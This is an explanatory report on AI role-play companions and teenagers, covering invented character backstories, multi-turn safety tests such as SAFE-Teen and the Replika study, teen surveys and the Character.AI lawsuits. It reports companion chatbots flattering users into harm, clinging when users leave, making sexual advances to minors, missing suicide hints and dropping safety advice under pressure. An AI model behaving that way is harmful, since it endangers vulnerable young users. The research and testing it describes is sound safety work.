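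The assumption is partly reasonable, since language models learn from text that includes many people's accounts of their lives. But RecoveryTeller's story didn't happen to anyone, and a character that claims a bereavement like one user's may claim a divorce like another's an hour later. A teenager who sees only their own chat could easily conclude that they have found the one person who understands them.

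Invented experience also lacks the practical detail of real experience. Goel and colleagues read 1,000 replies that human carers had written to one another. When carers described their own lives, they often included useful details, such as what to ask a care home or how a safety measure at home had failed. The models' replies kept much of the reassurance but replaced these details with general advice. A character can claim to have lost its father, but it can't draw on experience to tell a child what it is like to go back to school the week after the funeral.

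Many people may not want a chatbot to claim such a past. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, who preferred honesty from a chatbot to warmth. They had most often turned to AI because they feared the consequences of confiding in people, such as being judged or burdening those they loved. A grieving character could bring back that worry by giving the user someone else's grief to think about.

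Mentioning other people's experiences is often an honest alternative. When GPT-4o-mini refers to "many caregivers", it tells people that they aren't alone without claiming a life of its own. But the wording needs some care. Goel and colleagues object to "many caregivers have shared with me" because it implies that the model has listened to them personally.

### Roles and memories that carry over

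People who play a part repeatedly may take on some of its traits. In Namvarpour and colleagues' Reddit study, one poster felt that their personality outside the app was "moving toward the persona I use there", and another had come to resemble their characters more than was comfortable. Users can also pick up the manner of the character they talk to. One of Deng and colleagues' interviewees vented to a character, received increasingly harsh replies and said that it stayed "in my head". Afterwards this person was more likely to answer bluntly when someone crossed a line.

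A story that mirrors the user's life can be welcome. Ma and colleagues quote a user who tried male pronouns with characters, found that it felt amazing and realised that he was trans.

Users who play a character whose backstory mirrors their own may be rehearsing an identity built around their worst experience. If a girl whose parent has died plays a bereaved daughter every night, the role-play might help her express her grief, or it might leave less room for other parts of her identity. No study has tested either possibility with AI characters.

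Users can also confuse memories of chats with memories of real events. One poster in the Reddit study sometimes remembered an event and couldn't tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. This fits psychologists' finding that people often remember what happened but not where the memory came from, and that they make more mistakes when the possible sources are similar. A chat about an invented father's funeral should therefore be easier to mistake for a real event than a chat about dragons. But the evidence from AI users is a handful of posts, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

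The fear about characters based on the dead is that they will replace memories of the real person. One poster in Ma and colleagues' study warned a user who had recreated his girlfriend that the character "could eclipse your memory of your real girlfriend", and that he could lose her twice. Another replied that people have always talked at graves and imagined the answers. But a mourner imagines those answers from memory, while a chatbot produces new sentences, some of which the dead person would never have said. A child who lost a parent at six has fewer memories to check those sentences against than an adult would.

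### How fiction makes painful things easier to approach

Fictional distance is the gap between a story and one's own life that lets a person approach painful matters indirectly. Several posters in the Reddit study relied on it. One used fictional scenarios for painful experiences "because the distance makes them easier to process". Another found it easier to describe panic in a scene than to explain it to someone directly. For a third, starting a new role-play sometimes helped them understand an everyday problem. A user in Ma and colleagues' study found great comfort in working through trauma with characters while also seeing a therapist.

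Users have to judge for themselves whether such role-play helps, and the posts can't show whether they would have done better without it. Still, the accounts describe something teenagers have long done with diaries, novels and fan fiction, and a filter that blocked every sad character would keep them from doing it in role-play.

In the 1980s, the American drama therapist Robert Landy described how a person's emotional distance from a story affects them. With too little distance, emotion overwhelms them, while with too much they feel hardly anything and the story has no connection to their life. Drama therapists aim for the middle, where someone can feel an emotion and think about it at the same time.

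A backstory that mirrors the user's life reduces the distance between the user and the story. Suppose a boy whose father has died invents a sailor who never came home. He can grieve for the sailor's family and stop whenever he likes, because the story is officially about them. If the AI character's father died in the same month as the boy's, every remark about the character's father is also about the boy's own.

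Users can suddenly lose their emotional distance from a role-play, even when the character's history doesn't match their own. One person in Ma and colleagues' study was role-playing with a character who played an unfaithful partner trying to make amends. The character said the user had not been enough, which touched a real insecurity, and the user noticed they were crying. Another user, who had given only a first name, was alarmed when a stalker character used their full legal name.

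Sometimes it is better for a story to be closer to the user's life. A teenager who writes only about dragons may be avoiding a subject they would feel better for facing. It is hard to know when to move the story closer and how far.

### What therapy has that an app lacks

Therapists deliberately use role-play, including role-play that closely resembles the client's life. In the empty-chair technique, a client speaks to an imagined person, such as a dead parent, and may then change seats and answer as that person. This is a lot like talking to a character based on someone who has died, but it takes place under different conditions.

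In therapy, the therapist and client choose how closely a story resembles the client's life. They might begin with a fairy tale or a puppet and approach the real event weeks later, if at all. In an app, the resemblance depends on what the user types, what the memory system retrieves and what the model generates. A child whose mother has died could therefore encounter an imitation of her without anyone having judged whether the child is ready.

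A therapist can also see that a client has gone quiet or is breathing faster, and can pause the scene. Yu and colleagues' interviewees noticed that the characters in their extracts often missed much plainer signals. When one young person mentioned being hurt by others, a specialist wanted the character to ask what had happened. Confident answers can also cause problems, and the interviewees preferred questions that help a young person think.

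At the end of a therapy session, drama therapists usually help people leave their roles, for example by having them put away a prop, say their own name and talk about how the scene relates to their life. Open-ended chat has no set end, and the user may just fall asleep. Some of Yu and colleagues' interviewees proposed a neutral "lobby" character that would appear after a role-play and ask how it went. This would do part of what the therapist does, but nobody appears to have tested it with young people.

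Because of these differences, the success of role-play in therapy is weak evidence of how the same scene will affect a child alone on a phone late at night. Not all unsupervised role-play is dangerous, though. Children act out funerals and hospital visits without a therapist present.

### One bereavement, three characters

Suppose Sam, 15, lost his father in March. In the autumn he starts visiting Ines's shop with a broken watch. In one version, Ines's father also died when she was 15, and she has been miserable ever since. In another, he died when she was 15, but she slowly learned to cope with help from an aunt. In a third, her father is alive and often rearranges her tools.

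| | Same loss, despairing | Same loss, coping | Different life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First night | Sam mentions his father. Ines says hers died too and that nobody understood. Sam writes more than he has told anyone. | Ines says hers died too and that the first months were the worst. Sam writes a lot here as well. | Ines says she is sorry and asks what his father was like. Sam answers briefly and goes back to the watch. |
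| A week later | A stored note brings the subject up again. They compare sleepless nights. | The same note prompts Ines to ask whether Sam has an aunt, or anyone like her. | Sam decides that the watch belonged to a sailor who never came home. He and Ines look for the sailor's daughter. |
| Sixth week | Sam writes that it will never get better. Ines says that for her it never did. | Ines says she once thought so too, and remembers the first time she laughed again. | The daughter says it will never get better. Sam works out what he would like someone to tell her. |
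| Sam wants to stop | Ines says that he is the only one who understands her. He stays another hour. | Ines tells him to go and see his friends. | The watch runs again, and the story has an ending. |

The first night has the most support from research on AI users. Adults disclose more about themselves to chatbots that do the same, and most of the women in the RecoveryTeller trial felt closer to the chatbot that shared their illness. It is still an inference that a 15-year-old boy with a different trouble would respond the same way. Sam's brief answer to the version of Ines whose father is alive is also an inference, because no trial has compared a character whose life story matches the user's with one whose story differs.

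The evidence for the second week is more mixed. These systems ordinarily retrieve stored notes. The harm in comparing sleepless nights is inferred from research on human friendships, which found the rise in symptoms only in girls. The sailor's story resembles what posters in the Reddit study described, but their accounts can't establish that it would help Sam.

The sixth week matters most for Sam's safety, but the evidence from AI users is weakest there. Research on news reports and other media is the main reason to expect that the despairing Ines would deepen his hopelessness and the coping Ines would ease it. In the RecoveryTeller trial, some adults took hope from a chatbot character who had recovered, but at least one felt worse. Sam might react as that participant did and decide that Ines managed something he can't.

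The farewells in the table are based on earlier findings that companion apps often give clinging replies to a goodbye and that some users feel guilty about leaving. A despairing character has an obvious reason to cling, and Sam could feel guilty about leaving her. The coping version of Ines might cling too, since a comforting backstory doesn't control everything she says.

Giving Ines a different life from Sam's doesn't guarantee protection either. Sam may find her sympathy hollow and look for a character who has lost a father. He may edit her description so that her father has died, or the model may use its tools to add the death because it suits the mood of the conversation. Ines could also become so much like Sam that her story no longer gives him any distance from his own.

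Researchers could test the early steps without putting a grieving child at risk. They could let teenagers with a minor trouble, such as a failed exam, talk to a character who has either the same trouble or a different minor one, and keep the warmth and advice the same in both cases. They could then measure how close the teenagers felt to the character, how much they disclosed and whether they talked to anyone else about their trouble afterwards.

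## How a role-play becomes harmful over many turns

In the despairing version of Sam's story, Ines sympathises, remembers, agrees and asks him to stay, but she never tells him to do anything dangerous. A moderator who saw only one of her replies would probably allow it, but after six weeks of them Sam is more hopeless than when he started.

### Four replies that look harmless

One common safeguard is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "possible self-harm". The simplest kind scores each message separately. Suppose Leah, 16, spends an evening in Ines's shop, playing a traveller about to leave the harbour town. The table compares how such a classifier would assess four of Ines's replies with how someone who had read the whole conversation might.

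| Ines's reply | On its own | After what Leah has written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "They don't deserve you." | Ordinary comfort | Leah has fallen out with her two closest friends. |
| "Stay in bed, then. You know yourself best." | Respect for her choice | Leah was wondering whether to skip the school counsellor tomorrow. |
| "I'll keep it safe for you." | A kind line in a story | The traveller has handed Ines a ring. An hour ago, Leah mentioned giving her real guitar to her brother. |
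| "I'll wave until the boat is out of sight." | A farewell scene | The traveller has said she won't need a return ticket. |

Giving away treasured things and saying goodbye can be warning signs of suicide, though Leah may just be writing a sad story. A friend who knew about the guitar would probably ask if she was all right. Ines never asks, although each of her replies fits the message before it.

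The parents whom Yu and colleagues interviewed tended to react to single events, such as a mention of suicide, while the specialists in developmental psychology looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. A classifier that checks one message at a time can detect only single events, so it might flag a pirate's death and miss a pattern like Leah's.

### When failures begin

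In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test of only the first reply misses. They wrote 1,300 combinations of user, companion and situation. A language model played the user and steered the conversation towards a particular harm. Each of ten models in turn played the companion, without being told about the test. Another model judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully at any point.

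On average, 9.8% of dialogues with one reply were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of dialogues with seven. At seven replies, the rate ranged from 5% for the safest model to 58% for the least safe.

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so some increase in failures is inevitable, and their timing is more informative. In the seven-reply dialogues, 16% of failures began with the first reply, 40% with the second or third, 28% with the fourth or fifth and 16% with the sixth or seventh. Most failures therefore began after the first reply, but the risk did not keep growing with each reply. Seven replies may take only ten minutes, so these results are a poor guide to a relationship that lasts for months.

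The five safest models failed more often on harms that depend on a relationship (9.5%) than on the other categories, such as hate speech and self-harm (6.4%). The relationship harms were manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user. Two existing safety classifiers did not correctly label any example of these harms, even when Liao and colleagues supplied definitions.

### Agreement with whatever the user feels

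Language models tend to give people the answers they seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on human ratings is part of the cause, because people often prefer replies that match their own views. On a companion app, users can also rate a character's replies, which encourages more sycophancy.

In early 2025, researchers from Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry lab posed as teenagers on three companion apps: Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, one character supported a supposed 14-year-old's decision to drop out of school. When a tester described abuse by a father, another character took the tester's side by threatening "extreme measures" against the father, but its reply did nothing to make a child safer.

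The testers received such replies and reported that they were easy to reproduce. The tests can't show how often teenagers received them, because the testers were looking for failures and the assessment gives no overall rate.

Characters can also come to agree with a user gradually. The Consumer Federation of America, a US consumer group, tested chatbot characters with a user who was taking an antidepressant. Two of the characters eventually supported the user coming off the medication under the chatbot's supervision, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's.

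*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the user's own behaviour matters. The researchers used situations written by clinicians to simulate 32,555 conversations between 18 general chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. At certain points, they copied a conversation and continued it in different ways. For example, when a chatbot suggested outside help, the simulated teenager accepted in one copy and declined in the other.

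When users declined help, the chatbots' failure rate in handling emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points. Some of the chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and it occasionally shows why. One decided not to bring up counselling again because the "user already declined it". Respecting a refusal is often right, but here the chatbot dropped the subject with a teenager who might be in danger.

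In half of the conversations, the chatbot also received an instruction that identified the user as a teenager and told it to prioritise safety and avoid encouraging dependence. With that instruction, declining help raised the failure rate by only 1.6 points.

### Testing companion apps with simulated users

SAFE-Teen tested general chatbots answering as themselves. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested companion apps directly, mainly Replika. They worked as follows:

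1. They created nine simulated users: a man and a woman each with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder, and one man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played these users. A second program scored each message for how well it fitted the person and the situation, and asked for another attempt if the score was too low.
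3. Each simulated user had a paid Replika account with a "boyfriend" or "girlfriend", and first exchanged 40 rounds of ordinary getting-to-know-you conversation.
4. Each user then went through nine risky situations, with a limit of 15 turns for each. Four were specific to the user's condition and five were common to everyone, which made 25 different situations in all.
5. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or not, and as supportive, neutral, redirecting or boundary-setting. On 250 exchanges that people had also labelled, it agreed with them about harm 86.8% of the time.

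Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. That total includes the getting-to-know-you conversations, so the rate in the risky situations was probably higher.

| Situation | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- |
| Eating disorder: compensating for having eaten | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder: pledging to restrict food | 56.2% |
| PTSD: using alcohol or drugs to cope | 56.2% |
| Any user: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
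| Depression: withdrawing from people | 46.9% |
| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression: self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Depression: passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression: active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety: all four specific situations | 0% |

Replika did best on the subject that people worry about most, and worst when the user presented something harmful as self-discipline, relief or a wish to be left alone. To a depressed user who was withdrawing from others, it wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you," which could seem merely affectionate out of context.

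About 91% of Replika's replies were supportive or repeated the user's feelings back to them. Such replies are usually harmless, but 72% of them were harmful when the user had just announced or asked for help with something dangerous. Replika rarely redirected the conversation (3.3%) or set a boundary (1.4%), and those replies were almost never harmful.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with two romantic characters, avoiding the many openly described as toxic. Of the 1,586 replies, 35.7% were harmful. Again, the worst results came from supportive replies to users planning something dangerous.

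These numbers don't measure how often real users receive harmful replies. The simulated users were designed to stay on risky topics, while a real teenager might change the subject, laugh or log off. Several of the simulated users were clearly adults, including one with a daughter. Most of the rates for specific situations seem to rest on only a few dozen replies, and a mildly unwise reply counts the same as a dangerous one. Because simulated users can't be hurt, the test measures only what the apps write, not how it affects people.

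### Staying in character

A user who asks the model to play Ines wants it to stay in character, and the model writes the next line that best fits her. A sudden paragraph about helplines wouldn't fit. If her backstory says that her grief never eased, the consistent reply to Sam's despair is to tell him that it won't ease either.

Training a model to stay in character can weaken its ability to refuse harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on examples of role-play. Its role-play score rose from 21.5 to 27.6, but its average safety score fell from 95.1 to 83.3. Models answered harmful requests when playing the physicist Stephen Hawking as well as when playing villains. Current models are much stronger and may lose less of their safety.

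Safety training can also make characters less convincing. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play less moral characters less faithfully, because the training discourages the deceit, selfishness and cruelty that villains need. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) also finds a conflict between safety and good role-play, especially with villains, and cites research in which aggressive filtering made models much worse at creative writing. A 15-year-old writing a play has good reason to be annoyed if the model can't play a convincing murderer.

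The later *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) presents a method for portraying immoral characters more faithfully, and treats the balance between faithfulness and safety as a deployment decision. But a service can let a villain be as cruel as the plot requires and still watch for signs that the user is unwell, so for a teenager in trouble the choice is less stark than these studies suggest. The studies mostly measure whether a character answers harmful requests or behaves badly enough for the part.

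### When a real statement looks like part of the story

In most chats, "I won't need a return ticket" describes the user's plans, but in Leah's chat it is the traveller's line, and the obvious continuation is a farewell at the harbour. The model receives statements about the user and lines spoken by a character as the same plain text. Users often put gestures in italics, but they have no agreed way to mark a sentence as being about themselves.

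Fiction adds to the problem because teenagers who use a story to say what they can't say directly may disguise the statements that matter most. But most deaths in stories are only plot events. If Ines stopped the role-play to ask about suicide after every shipwreck, Leah would soon stop writing about shipwrecks, or about anything that troubled her.

None of the tests described here compared responses to the same warning sign inside and outside a story. Juneja and Lomidze told their simulated users to avoid narration and stage directions, so the failures on Replika occurred with little fictional framing, and results for role-play could be worse.

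There is better evidence about hints in ordinary conversation, which chatbots often miss. In the 2025 companion tests, a researcher posing as a teenage girl said that she was hearing voices, and later that she was thinking of going out into the woods. According to Sanford, the companion replied that this sounded like an adventure. In a similar conversation on Character.AI, a character at first showed concern about a user who was hearing voices and not eating, but then dropped that concern and welcomed the idea of a camping trip away from people.

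The same testers found that Character.AI usually responded to obvious statements about self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable reply. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November and similarly found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

In SAFE-Teen, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases that contained them. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager did not change that rate, although it reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The standard was strict, because a chatbot failed a case if it failed any version of the situation, and a reply could fail by omitting a necessary question or a suggestion to seek help from a person.

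The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. At the start of conversations, it almost always mentioned the detail that clinicians had marked as important, but in 30% of cases it didn't treat that detail as a risk. When the reasoning identified a danger but the plan left out something the situation required, 58% of replies failed, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. A model could therefore mention both Leah's guitar and the traveller's ticket in its reasoning and still write the farewell.

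### Early instructions in a long chat

A service usually puts its safety instructions at the start of the text that the model reads. After several hours, thousands of words of conversation separate those instructions from the latest message. The conversation also contains many examples of how the character behaves. If Ines has agreed with Leah twenty times, the most natural continuation is for her to agree again. Something Leah said on the first day, such as her age, may no longer be in the text the model reads.

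Not every long chat becomes less safe. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as a vampire and a queen for more than 100 rounds, and asked them harmful questions at different points. At first, the models answered more of these questions when playing a character than when not. As the conversations went on, the characters faded and the models refused more often, until they behaved much as they would without a character.

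The researchers suggest that the character description loses influence as the conversation grows. A written safety rule could presumably fade in the same way, while refusals learned in training survive. But the conversations they studied were harmless interviews and everyday requests, and the dangerous questions were mostly blunt and came without warning. Leah's conversation moves towards danger gradually, with each reply setting up the next.

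Pressure from the user may matter more than the length of the conversation. SAFE-Teen continued copies of the same conversation in two ways, with the simulated teenager either accepting the chatbot's refusal or using emotional pressure to keep asking. Pressure raised failures by about 12 points on diagnosing mental illness and on help with substance misuse, and by about 10 on medication advice. Because the copies were identical up to the teenager's response, length can't explain these increases. The instruction for teenagers reduced them but didn't remove them.

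*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, describes how a chatbot under such pressure can gradually start to offer too much certainty, imply that it is responsible for the user, or take on a role like a clinician's. A teenager who has come to rely on a character might apply this pressure without meaning to, by asking for reassurance every night.

### Drift towards romance and sex

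Role drift is a character's gradual move away from the role the user asked for. For example, a mentor character compliments the user, then admits to being lonely, then asks whether the user feels the same. If the user answers politely, the flirtation becomes part of the story, and the model is more likely to continue it.

A character should stop when the user tells it to, but some posters in the Reddit study described characters that carried on. The fictional frame probably contributes. Romantic fiction contains many characters who say no and are later won over, so a model may treat a real "stop" as part of the plot. It can also take "I'm 14" as a fact about the user's character rather than the user. Namvarpour and colleagues also review studies in which sexualised chats continued after users had said they were minors.

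By 2025, Character.AI had added protections for teenagers in response to lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old. When Common Sense Media tested it from teen accounts that year, the protections blocked many of the sexual prompts. But in one voice conversation, a character was willing to continue the conversation sexually after the tester had clearly said they were 14.

Later that year, ParentsTogether Action (2025), a US campaign group, had adults use child accounts to talk to 50 Character.AI characters for 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions of all kinds, about one every five minutes. In one, a 34-year-old teacher character confessed romantic feelings to a supposed 12-year-old. According to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*, the testers sometimes pushed boundaries, but some characters made sexual advances without any prompting. The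 five-minute figure therefore overstates what a typical child would have encountered, but a child could still have received sexual advances without seeking them.

Both tests cover Character.AI as it was before it closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company has since gone bankrupt. Teenagers can still find similar characters elsewhere, and Juneja and Lomidze's results for risky sexual role-play come from Replika.

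Romantic and sexual drift seems easier to prevent than missed hints of suicide. In SAFE-Teen, the instruction for teenagers cut failures on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%. It explicitly told the chatbots to avoid romantic role-play, which is much simpler than recognizing an indirect hint of suicide, such as Leah's mention of a boat. The chatbots in that test also had no character to maintain. On a companion app, the same instruction might conflict with a description of the character as the user's devoted boyfriend.

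## What surveys, field studies and lawsuits show about harm

Researchers need to study real people instead of simulated users to learn whether AI characters harm anyone. A survey can reach thousands of teenagers, but its results depend on what they remember and how they interpret the questions. A field study can record moods as they change, though most have followed adults. A lawsuit can reveal one child's conversations, but families sue only after something has gone wrong.

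### What teenagers report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center, asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction with chatbots, and published the results in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% of the teenagers had used a conversational chatbot at least once or twice, and 47.1% of these users reported at least one of the 13 kinds of interaction. The university once describes the 47.1% as a share of everyone surveyed, but Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, also gives it as a share of users. If it is a share of users, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed reported such an interaction.

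The rates for individual harms vary widely:

| What the teenagers reported | Share of chatbot users |
| --- | --- |
| A request for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| Feeling manipulated or pressured | 23.1% |
| Encouragement to do something unethical or illegal | 18.7% |
| False information about them | 17% |
| Messages promoting self-harm or suicide | 13–15% |
| Dishonesty | 12.1% |
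| Bias | 9% |

The 47.1% therefore includes both a teenager who disliked being asked for an address and one whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. All 13 items describe only interactions, so the survey can't show how many teenagers came to harm afterwards. It also covers chatbot conversations in general, not just role-play. A teenager who reports encouragement to break the law may have asked for it, heard it from a villain in a story or received it unprompted.

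Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers did, including pressure to reveal secrets and encouragement towards self-harm. Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers reported many of them more often than LGBTQ+ teenagers. The second result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that LGBTQ+ youth face more risk online. Boys were also more likely to use chatbots for friendship, emotional support and romance, so they may have had more of the conversations in which these harms occur. Some younger teenagers and boys may also have answered less seriously, and joke answers can noticeably inflate the rate of a rare experience.

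The wording of the questions probably matters too. In this survey, 49.2% of chatbot users (about 30% of all teenagers) had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support, and more than a third (at least 20% of all teenagers) had done so for romantic companionship. In Robb and Mann's 2025 survey of the same age group, the figures were 12% and 8%. Use may have grown, but a gap this large suggests that the two surveys asked different things. Rates of harm could change just as much with a different questionnaire.

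The survey results are more consistent about discomfort. Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that a third of companion users in the 2025 survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Unpleasant moments with chatbots are probably common among teenagers. The 13–15% figure for self-harm and suicide is much less certain, although even a fraction of that rate would mean a great many children.

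### Two weeks with role-play characters

Deng and colleagues measured people's moods while they were using AI characters. The 102 participants were adults in Australia who had already used role-play companions. For a week, each spent about ten minutes a day on a research platform with 500 characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. They then spent a week without the platform.

Each day, participants chose an emoji for their mood when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They also completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question measure of depression, before the first week, at the end of it and a week later. Software sorted them into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

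| Group | People | Depression during the week of use | Depression during the week without | Exchanges flagged as risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 57 | No clear change | No clear change | 24% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | 6% |
| Mild distress | 10 | Fell | Reported to have risen | 11% |
| High on all three measures | 23 | Fell | No clear change | 9% |

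Mood tended to rise during the daily sessions in every group, though in the anxious group the rise could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues conclude that the characters can bring short-term relief "while masking longer-term deterioration". The main evidence for deterioration comes from the mild distress group, where depression scores went back up in the second week. Several members approached or passed the usual threshold for moderate depression.

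This group had only ten people, and the statistics for the rise are inconsistent. The study reports a Z of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040. Z measures how far a result is from what chance would typically produce, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance were at work. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. But a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so chance alone would produce a change at least this large nearly three times in ten.

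The p-value is probably the incorrect figure. Z is about six times the reported strength of the trend in this test (1.05 and 0.174), as it is in the same group's other two tests. The group was also less depressed at the end of the second week than at the start of the first. The 23 people with the highest distress improved even more clearly over the two weeks.

That improvement is not good evidence of a benefit either. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how similar people would have felt after two weeks without the characters. The researchers also grouped people by their first-day scores. People who score unusually high on one day tend to score closer to their average the next time, so depression in the two distressed groups would probably have fallen anyway.

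The anxious group showed some sign of trouble, as its mood declined from the first day of use to the sixth. But the group had only 12 members, and the decline was no longer significant over the full week. Deng and colleagues tested dozens of overlapping stretches of days across the four groups and found a significant trend in only two, both in the anxious group. Two such results can easily appear by chance.

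The study also left out the people most likely to be harmed, since it included only adults and excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment. Ten minutes a day is also short compared with the nightly conversations some teenagers describe on Reddit.

### Risky content and types of character

A moderation tool from OpenAI screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked the ones it flagged. Healthy users had by far the highest share of risky exchanges. Most of these involved violence or harassment, often within a story. In one, a participant gleefully fought alongside a villain from a Japanese cartoon. In another, a participant and a Spider-Man character complained about "fat cats", which counted as harassment.

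The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to who is in trouble, and a service that used it to look for vulnerable users would mostly find people role-playing fight scenes. Only 70 exchanges were flagged for self-harm. They made up 0.6% of exchanges in the most distressed group and 0.4% in the healthy group, but these flags could also come from fiction. One flagged exchange began when a participant asked a criminal character from a television show whether he would rather die or go to prison.

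The type of character also affected mood somewhat. With mentors and supportive friends, average mood rose in all four groups, by 0.25 to 0.75 points on the emoji scale. It also rose with antagonists, including by 0.80 points in the anxious group, so a harsh character isn't necessarily bad for an adult who has chosen one.

Romantic companions had the least consistent results. Mood rose by 0.82 points in the anxious group, did not change in the mild distress group, and fell by 0.12 in the most distressed group. None of these changes was statistically significant at the usual level. Participants also chose their own characters, and those already feeling low may have been more likely to pick a romantic one. Deng and colleagues call romantic characters a particularly high risk for vulnerable users, a claim that their data make worth testing but don't establish.

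### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court that October. According to Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide*, she alleged that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) adds that she described him as emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

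The companies also settled four similar cases brought by other families in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Some of the families had lost a child to suicide, while others said the chatbots had caused psychological harm. One 2024 suit, described in Scientific American, alleged that the chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves and to be violent towards parents who limited their use of the app. The families' claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. The families also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024.

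On 7 January 2026, a court filing in Garcia's case announced a "mediated settlement in principle" with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. About a week after the announcement, Character.AI and the law firm representing the families said they would keep working together on youth safety.

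Sewell's age, his death, the lawsuit and the agreement to settle are matters of record. His mother alleged that he was dependent on the chatbot and that it contributed to his death. No court decided whether these allegations were true or whether the companies were responsible for his death.

Later accounts sometimes blur these differences. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, state as fact that the chatbot discussed suicide with him extensively and did not encourage him to talk to his family or a professional. These claims may be accurate, but no trial tested them.

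The settlement is weak evidence for either side. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a public trial would be expensive and painful. A family may settle to avoid years of testimony about their child. Because the case settled, no jury heard experts for both sides argue over the full conversations and the boy's medical history.

A trial might still have left the question of cause open. According to JURIST, Sewell had been struggling with his mental health. A complete chat log could show what the character wrote each night and whether it ever suggested getting help, but not what would have happened to him without the character. Lawsuits also begin with a death or an injury, so they can't show how many teenagers had similar conversations and were unharmed or helped.

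### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

A survey that included Sam, the bereaved 15-year-old who talks to Ines, would record a depressed boy who uses an AI character. If many users are like Sam, users will be more depressed than other teenagers even if the characters have no effect. The survey result would look much the same whether Ines is making his grief worse or he would feel even lower without her.

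There is good evidence that distressed young people seek out chatbots. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About one in five had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and the share was higher among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. McBain and colleagues estimate that about 5 million of the 8 million young people who had sought such advice had told nobody. Parents who notice their child getting worse may therefore not know that a chatbot is involved, and a researcher who asks those parents won't find out either.

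The experiment by Kim and colleagues also linked anxiety to a preference for the warm chatbot. The link remained when the researchers accounted for either the children's existing use of AI or their mental health diagnoses. Anxious children may therefore find a warm chatbot more attractive whether or not they already use AI a lot.

Something else may also cause both the distress and the chatbot use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A child whose parents belittle them has reason to be unhappy and to want a listener who won't. The researchers measured everything at the same time, so they couldn't tell which came first.

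Following the same adolescents over time helps with this problem, but few studies have done so. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes one from China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is the clearest result so far for minors, and it suggests that distress leads to heavy use more than the reverse. However, the study looked at dependence on AI in general, and a character that claims to share a child's bereavement might affect the child differently from a homework helper.

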